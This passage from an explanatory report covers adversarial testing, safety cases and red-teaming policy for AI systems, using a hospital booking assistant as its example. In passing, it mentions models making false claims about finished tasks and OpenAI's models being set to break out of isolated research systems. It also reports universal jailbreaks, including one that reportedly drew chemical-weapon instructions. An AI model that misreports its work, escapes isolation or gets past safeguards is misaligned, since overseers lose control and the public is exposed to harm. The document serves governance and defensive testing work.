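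A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the assistant discloses a record to the wrong person in one reply out of 10,000, and the monitoring program misses one leak in ten, whatever the cause. One reply in 100,000 would then be an unnoticed leak. But if half the leaks come from outdated permissions, and the program misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, it misses 55 percent of leaks, and unnoticed leaks would be five and a half times as common as the hospital thought.

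The hospital could narrow its claim to say only that the assistant will not disclose records to people who are not on the list. That would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't help the wife. A better response is to make permissions expire after a year unless the patient renews them, and to let patients remove a name by telling any receptionist. The case then needs a new subclaim, that the people on the list are the ones patients currently want there. To test it, staff could phone 300 randomly chosen patients who have named a relative. If every name is right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share that are wrong.

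An AI auditor with the same design documents might also have found the fault, and the hospital would have had to change its argument in the same way. The finding is useful, whoever makes it, because it refutes an assumption that several pieces of evidence depended on.

### What attacks can reveal about trustworthiness

Patients might want the hospital to demonstrate more than privacy. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Human adversarial testing provides good evidence about some of them and almost none about others. The ratings in the table are a judgement about what attacks can reveal and are not part of the framework.

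| Characteristic | Evidence from human adversarial testing | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Partial | Testers find a wrong cancellation, but a random sample of real bookings gives a better idea of how often it happens |
| Safe | Direct, for the dangers testers find | The assistant offers a patient with chest pain an appointment on Thursday |
| Secure and resilient | Direct for security, partial for resilience | Specialists try to reach other patients' records, but only a drill shows how quickly the clinic can recover |
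| Accountable and transparent | Almost none | Written duties and published reports show who answers for a fault |
| Explainable and interpretable | Almost none | A tester can catch a false explanation but not see what caused the reply |
| Privacy-enhanced | Partial | Testers find a leak, but not how long the supplier keeps conversations |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Partial | A deaf patient recognises an insult, but a difference between groups takes many comparisons to detect |

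NIST (2025) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Even direct evidence from attacks is limited, because it is usually better evidence of the seriousness than of the likelihood.

A successful attack is direct evidence of a privacy failure, because the tester obtains someone else's record. But the hospital could pass every such test while its supplier kept all the conversations for ten years or used them to train another model. To detect this, an auditor would have to read the contract and inspect the supplier's storage.

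Some bias, such as an insult, shows up in a single reply, but other bias appears only across many replies that each look reasonable. Suppose the assistant offers a late appointment to 20 percent of patients who write in standard English and 25 percent of those who write in dialect. No tester would notice this from a few conversations. The hospital would need about 1,100 matched requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A program can send the requests, but people who speak the dialect should check that they sound natural.

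Testers assessing explainability can disprove an explanation but can't supply the right one. If the assistant says it offered Thursday because nothing earlier was free, a tester who can see the booking system may find an empty slot on Tuesday, which shows that the explanation is false. Finding out why the model chose Thursday would take controlled changes to the request or an examination of the model's internal workings.

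### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines model testing, red teaming and field testing. According to the *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming puts an application under stress to induce failures, and field testing examines good and bad effects in regular use. Field testing can also help to show how often an effect occurs and whom it affects.

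Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used harmless scenarios to stand in for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers:** The application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. This stood in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** It had to respect a user's diet and preferences, which stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
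- **Pathfinder:** It had to give accurate travel advice. This stood in for the risk that a model states falsehoods with confidence.

Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts for each scenario. In the red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. A refusal to give permitted information could also count as a failure. Field testers used the applications to get information for themselves, then filled in a questionnaire. The red teamers' questionnaire included a question about whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario, so they could report failures that nobody had specified.

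Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations and made 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a rule. They found a violation in 185 judgements, found none in 445, and could not tell in the other 111 (15 percent). These figures are not failure rates, because they mix all three kinds of test and some conversations had more than one annotator. But they show that human judges are sometimes unsure whether an application has broken a rule, even when the rule is about recipes or television plots.

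NIST combined the annotators' and testers' answers into a score of up to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The table shows NIST's examples for three applications.

| | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

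NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the overall score is the worst of the three test results, and each kind of test produced the worst result in one column. Red teaming alone would have given the meal planner a score of 3.39 instead of 6.30.

This supports using all three methods, but three examples are not much evidence. The methods also used different prompts and questions, and NIST has not yet added uncertainty estimates to the scores.

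The people who used an application sometimes disagreed with those who read the conversations afterwards. In field testing, the TV application scored worse on users' answers than on annotators' labels (5.00 against 3.58), while Pathfinder scored better on users' answers (1.67 against 3.06). A hospital that asked only patients or only clinicians could therefore get a misleading result.

The example scores cover only validity and reliability, the first of the seven characteristics. A low score on TV Spoilers would be weak evidence about patient privacy, because few people will try as hard to learn how a series ends as a stalker will to find someone. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

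Testing can find many flaws and still fail to provide assurance, as another ARIA exercise shows. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 AI researchers attacked leading systems for two days in October 2024 and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST did not publish the results, reportedly because of political pressure. Developers who took part may have learned from the findings, but buyers of the systems could not use them in an assurance case.

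### How AI developers use safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

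OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

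The argument for safety changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet rely on the model to behave well. When staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's code, so safety depends much more on the model's own behaviour. Evidence that nobody could break the isolation would be central to the safety argument during research, but nearly irrelevant once staff are using the model for real work.

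In this account, programs do much of the attacking. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated research systems, and an automated attacker rechecks the most advanced models before release. Third parties also test the most capable models. After release, people and AI agents work together to look for users who misuse a model.

Outside testing, some of it by human experts, already supplies evidence that a safety case could use. AISI found universal jailbreaks, so the developer of GPT-5.6 could not honestly claim in a safety case that nobody can jailbreak the model. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that other safeguards, such as monitoring and closing accounts, limit the harm a jailbreak can do. A safety case has to explain why the safeguards are good enough despite the jailbreaks, whereas a system card can report both without that explanation.

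OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine more of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The hospital's repair leaves some outdated permissions in place. Suppose 4,000 patients have named a relative, and each year 80 of them fall out with that person without telling the clinic. If permissions last a year, an outdated one will remain in place for six months on average, so about 40 will exist at any time. Renewing permissions every three months would cut this to about 10. But patients would have to make 16,000 renewals a year instead of 4,000, and some who depend on a carer would miss appointments because they forgot to renew.

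More testing might improve these estimates, but it can't determine how many missed appointments are worth one fewer outdated permission. The accountable decision-maker has to choose, and then either accept the remaining risk or delay the launch.

A program could apply a launch rule, such as requiring fewer than 20 outdated permissions, and might do so more consistently than a manager. But someone would still have to choose that limit and decide whether the rule covers a case its author did not foresee.

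The stronger reason to require a person is that patients are owed an answer if the decision goes wrong. A woman whose husband finds her at the clinic can ask a manager to explain the choice, and the hospital can discipline or replace that manager. A program can produce an explanation, but it has no job or professional licence to lose. Brundage and colleagues likewise hold that people are ultimately responsible for AI development. This argument does not depend on human skill, so it would still hold if programs did all the attacking perfectly.

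Naming the person who decides whether to accept the risk makes it harder for the supplier, the clinic and the security team each to assume that one of the others accepted it. That person need not carry all the responsibility. The hospital can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, which a single manager may be unable to do.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. 日本時事新聞 describes the advisory group and the board committee as still in place that November.

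This separates advice from decisions, but the leaders who accept the risk also have an interest in releasing the product. The hospital has a similar problem, because its managers accept risks that patients bear. Before a manager decides, the hospital could ask patients who have left a violent partner how often permissions should expire.

### When a signature is a formality

A human decision-maker adds little if the decision is never in doubt. The manager may receive a 200-page case the afternoon before launch, lack the knowledge to question it, or have no power to reject it. A manager who signs under the kind of launch pressure some interviewees in the Chinese study described is formally accountable but has not really judged the risk.

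The formula for updating on a clean test also applies to approvals. Suppose half of all assurance cases are sound, and a manager approves 95 percent of the sound ones and 90 percent of the unsound ones. Her approval raises the probability that a case is sound from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If she approved 20 percent of the unsound ones, it would rise to 83 percent.

Refusals and delays are better evidence than signed approvals that a review can stop work. According to eWeek, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was costly, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in. It shows that OpenAI will stop a run after an incident, though it is weaker evidence that its reviewers would stop one beforehand.

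A signature that is only a formality can do harm by reassuring patients who think somebody has weighed the evidence, or by giving the hospital a junior manager to blame. The hospital can reduce this danger by choosing a signatory who has the power to delay the launch and whose bonus doesn't depend on it. She should receive the assurance case early enough to question the testers, and she should record which doubts remain and why she accepts them.

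Her approval should also lapse when the evidence no longer applies to the system. If the supplier replaces the language model, the review of the access controls may still be valid, but the hospital would have to rerun the tests with doctored letters before she could decide whether to accept the risk of the new version.

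## What laws and standards require, and what outside testers can do

The hospital can question its own testers, but it did not build the language model behind its assistant. For that part of its case, it relies on the developer's tests, which the hospital may never see. Where the developer sells the model partly determines how much testing it must do and who can read the results.

Four questions help in comparing the laws, standards and guides: whether each calls for adversarial testing, whether humans must do it, whether any tester must be independent of the developer, and whether anyone must disclose the results.

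### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest binding duty, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which can do many kinds of task and could cause harm on a large scale. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

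An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules would cover an assistant that decided which emergency patients to treat first, but probably not a booking assistant.

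Article 55 does not require people to carry out the attacks or any of the testers to be outsiders. The Act's list of required documents refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so testing by the developer alone can satisfy the requirement. The article also does not require publication, and it requires the authorities to treat what they receive, including trade secrets, as confidential.

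### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a detailed, voluntary way to meet these duties. If a provider signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code, although following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Meta refused to sign but remains bound by the Act, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

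The Code lists red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and simulations. But it requires signatories to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to check whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Open-ended testing is the right response to failures that nobody specified in advance, but the Code does not require a person to do it, so an AI auditor with a broad brief might qualify.

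The Code's requirements for people mostly concern those who design and interpret the tests. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which members can show by having a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years of relevant work experience. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Affected groups can contribute through interviews and community consultations, which the Code lists as ways to gather background information, but a signatory can choose other methods.

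These qualifications favour scientists and engineers. In *Fit for Deployment?*, law professor Effoduh argues that red teams also need lawyers. During a 2023 exercise, Effoduh saw a model make false statements about a living person and recognised possible defamation, which colleagues might have recorded only as a "problematic output". Legal harms also vary by country. Germany and the United States, for example, define unlawful hate speech differently. This is one participant's argument, not a comparison of teams with and without lawyers. A lawyer could at least tell the hospital which leaks it must report to a regulator.

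The Code normally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own teams. It makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, and for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

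The AI Office gets a detailed report on each model, usually by the day of release. The report contains all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to requiring a safety case. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The hospital may therefore see far less of the evidence than the AI Office does.

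The Code also covers who is accountable for decisions. Under its model arrangement, the executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees both, with advice from internal auditors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing these duties, because its legal analysis found that this part of the Code most needed clarifying. The arrangement gives the board a source of advice that does not depend on launching the product, but the people who want to launch it still own the risks.

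### Whether anyone checks

The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

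The AI Office has begun to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes formal requests that the office sent on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, which complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers say about themselves. Even if a developer's report is thorough, a regulator has to trust the developer if it cannot repeat any of the tests.

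### The United States

US federal policy has no equivalent general duty. Since the 2023 executive order was revoked, the government has relied largely on voluntary testing. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) refers to agreements that let the government evaluate unreleased models from Microsoft, Google and xAI.

The government can still step in after a model is released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks.

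California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved. The law does not require adversarial testing by name, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no third party took part.

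New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU Code requires much more testing than California's law, but most of the evidence goes to a regulator. California's law requires a public summary regardless of the regulator's opinion of it, so a hospital in the EU or California can read the summary.

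### Standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct problems, and an outside body can certify that it does. The standard leaves the choice of tests to the organisation and does not specifically require red teaming. A certificate is therefore evidence that the hospital's supplier has a process for finding and fixing faults, but very weak evidence that nobody can get the assistant to leak a record. ISO's 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems offers guidance but sets no requirements.

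The UK has no general law that requires adversarial testing of AI models, but it has a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). To claim that they follow the code, developers must test models and systems before release as part of a security assessment. The code also recommends that they use independent security testers.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) recommends red teaming and benchmarks, encourages third-party testing, and compares disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red teaming in 2024 that covers planning, staffing and carrying out an exercise. Japan's 2025 AI law does not require any of this and contains no penalties. Both countries' guidance explains how to do red teaming in more detail than the American state laws do, but developers do not have to follow it.

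| Instrument | Force in December 2026 | Adversarial testing? | By people? | Independent testers? | Disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Yes | Not specified | Not required | To the authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a route to compliance | Yes, to test safeguards | Qualified teams; attacks can be automated | Yes, with two exceptions | Full report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
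| US federal policy | Mostly voluntary | No general duty | No | Government testing by agreement | No general duty |
| California's frontier-AI law | Binding | Not by name | No | No, but developers must report any involvement | Public summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Not by name | No | No | Public framework; incident reports to the state |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Not by name | No | Only auditors, for certification | No public results |
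| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Security testing | Not specified | Recommended | No public results |
| Singapore's generative AI framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Not specified | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Japan's red teaming guide | Voluntary | Recommended | Describes a human team | Not required | Not required |

None of these laws or standards requires a person to play the attacker. Where they call for human involvement, the role is to design the tests, check them independently or take responsibility for the result.

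### What makes a tester independent

The EU Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines an independent external evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. Whether a tester meets this definition depends largely on who pays the tester, who chooses the targets and who controls publication.

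A tester can take a developer's fee without depending on it. A firm that earns 5 percent of its income from one developer can afford to lose the contract, but a firm that earns 60 percent probably can't. The Code does not limit this share. Government funding, such as AISI's, removes this financial pressure but can introduce political pressure. NIST, for example, reportedly withheld the results of a red-teaming exercise for political reasons.

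A developer also gains influence by choosing the tester. Suppose five qualified firms would find a serious flaw with probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If a hospital's managers think there is a 50 percent chance that the system has the flaw, a clean result from a firm picked at random should lower their estimate to 33 percent. If the developer picked the weakest firm, they should lower it only to 47 percent. The Code lets signatories appoint their own evaluators but makes them explain the choice to the AI Office. A regulator could reduce the problem further by assigning firms from an approved list.

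Testers who cannot choose what to test may miss more important problems, even if their work is excellent. For example, if a contract covers only biological weapons, a tester who notices that the model makes false claims about finished tasks may have no time or permission to investigate.

A developer that controls what testers publish can undo the other safeguards. Suppose ten independent firms test a model, six find serious flaws, and the developer allows only the other four to publish. Readers will see only the four clean results, even though every firm was honest. The Code lets outside evaluators control the publication of their findings, but only within any existing confidentiality agreements, which could still be very restrictive.

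Independence also depends on who needs the assurance. The hospital's two security specialists are independent of the supplier, but the hospital chose and paid them. They may be independent enough for the managers, who want to know whether to trust the supplier, but patients with doubts about the hospital itself have reason to ask for different testers.

### What each kind of access allows a tester to establish

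Outside testers often have much less access than the developer's own staff. The table shows what they gain from each kind.

| Access | What the tester can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released product, through a chat window or programming interface | That an outsider can cause a particular failure | Whether a failed attack met a safeguard or a model that lacked the ability |
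| The model's written reasoning | Signs that it recognised a test or misunderstood a request | Anything that influenced the model but does not appear in the text |
| A version with few or no safeguards | What harm the model could do if the safeguards failed | How hard it is to get past them |
| The model's internal workings | Weaknesses that are hard to find from outside, and possible causes of a failure | Whether an attacker without this access could exploit them |
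| Staff, documents, logs and unreleased models | Whether the developer follows its own rules, and how it handled past incidents | How the public will use the product |

Giving testers more access makes their search more thorough but not more realistic. An attack that requires access to the model's internal workings is a serious threat if anyone can download the model, and a smaller one if the developer keeps it on its own servers.

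Under the EU Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than one already assessed are exempt. Signatories also promise not to train their models on these test runs without permission, because repeating a test on a model trained on it could make the model look safer than it is.

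Embedded evaluation goes further by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026. OpenAI has already named embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator could check, for example, whether anyone read the alerts from a monitoring program, which attacks through a chat window would not reveal.

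Evaluators who work inside a company for months can also become less independent, since they may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for another contract. The Commission plans to discuss cooling-off periods and rotation at a workshop in January 2027. It is also asking, but has not yet settled, when a company may redact or delay a report and whether the report should include a statement on how the missing material affects its conclusions, if at all.

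### The case for protecting good-faith testers

Many testers have no contract with the developer. A researcher who tries to get a dangerous answer from a chatbot usually breaks its terms of use, even if they plan to report the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say researchers may therefore not feel safe reporting what they find. The threat of legal action mainly discourages reports from the testers a developer would want to hear from, since people who intend to misuse a jailbreak will not report it anyway.

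Some companies invite reports but restrict what the reporter can say afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

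Other companies offer even less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with partly redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may be discouraged from acknowledging reports because a record of a known flaw could help someone sue them, but they do not show that this is why xAI failed to answer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both writers have direct experience and a professional interest in better treatment of testers.

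Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who have post-release access under the Code. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

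This promise does not cover a stranger who finds a jailbreak at home. It also binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or a person whose data the tester saw could still take legal action. A legal safe harbour, which would protect testers who follow set rules, could fill these gaps. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call such protection essential for good-faith researchers.

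The rules would have to distinguish testing from data theft. Suppose a stranger tries the hospital's live assistant and it reveals another patient's appointment. She does patients a service if she stops, deletes the reply and tells the hospital. But collecting 500 more appointments to strengthen her report would cause a much larger privacy breach, whatever her motives.

### Developers' reasons for limits

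Developers have a strong reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, because publishing it would show attackers what to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. The argument is weaker for a confidentiality agreement that never expires, although a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another.

Contracts also protect trade secrets and users' data. Deep access creates a security risk, since someone could steal the model through a tester's account or computer. The EU Code therefore requires outside evaluators to have security procedures and to protect confidential information. It also lets developers consider the security risk when deciding how much access to give. These are good reasons to vet the few testers who need to see a model's internal workings, but they don't justify preventing a member of the public from describing a reply that any user could get.

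According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also justifies excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. But the buttons only let people complain about single replies, not explain the jailbreak method, and Google would need to know the method to fix the underlying weakness.

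Open channels also attract poor reports. Suppose a developer receives 2,000 reports a month, of which 40 describe real and new flaws. If each report takes half an hour to check, staff will spend 1,000 hours, or 25 hours for each flaw. If better information in the reports let staff dismiss the other 1,960 in five minutes each, the total would fall to about 183 hours, or less than five per flaw. A long form could collect that information, but it might also put off some of the 40 people with useful reports.

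### FLARE-AI and the search for a common channel

A 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre argued that reporting flaws in AI was neither simple nor consistent across organisations. The FLARE-AI paper, which Longpre also helped lead, examines this problem in 12 existing reporting systems and describes a new one. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and people who run incident databases.

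Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously, while 9 allowed public disclosure. Allowing disclosure is consistent with the complaint about non-disclosure agreements, because a company can run an open programme for ordinary security holes and a secret one for biological jailbreaks. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions. Several requested the model's name but not its version or the product in which the reporter used it, although developers said they needed those details to fix a flaw.

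Flaws that affect several companies are especially burdensome to report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If the finder tells only one developer, the others may never hear about it, because developers seldom seem to share reports with competitors.

FLARE-AI lets a person write one report for all of them. It works like this:

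1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For such material, which may be illegal even to possess, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept a submission.
2. It shows only the questions that fit the case. Six are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields.
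3. It suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report.
4. The reporter can download the report, choose who gets it, or do both. Each recipient gets the same file in a format that its software can read.

This form would cover the false confirmations from the hospital's assistant, because the form accepts reports of any flaw, not just security holes. If the language model caused them, one report could reach the model's developer and warn others who use the model.

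FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped the team remove confusing questions. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also does not produce the reports that regulators require.

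### Arrangements that could satisfy both sides

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, judge their severity by a common standard and alert every affected developer. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the finder could publish it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

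A clearinghouse would deal with several objections. Developers would get time for repairs, and its staff could filter out poor reports. Finders would know when they could speak publicly, and a company would no longer be the only judge of how serious its own flaws were. The main danger is that someone might steal the clearinghouse's collection of working attacks. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but if a system keeps no records, its operators cannot tell the public how many flaws remain unfixed. A clearinghouse could keep the date, severity and repair status of each flaw and delete the wording of the attack once the affected developers had it.

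Programmers can often fix a software security hole completely, but AISI expected to find more jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had fixed. Publishing full details after six weeks could therefore help attackers even when the developer has acted promptly. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a better rule would let the finder reveal, after the deadline, that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and whether the fix passed a retest, but not how to carry it out.

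Anthropic has accepted some of these terms. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and allows them to tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones because of outside pressure after the government shut down access to the model. The programme does not pay finders, and its terms do not show how well it works. But they make it harder to argue that every jailbreak programme needs permanent secrecy.

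The hospital could adopt similar terms without waiting for a new law or clearinghouse. It could put a contact address on the assistant's web page, promise not to take action against people who stop at the first private record they see, and answer each report within a few days. Its contract could require the supplier to tell it about known flaws and to let the hospital publicly describe any flaw 30 business days after reporting it.
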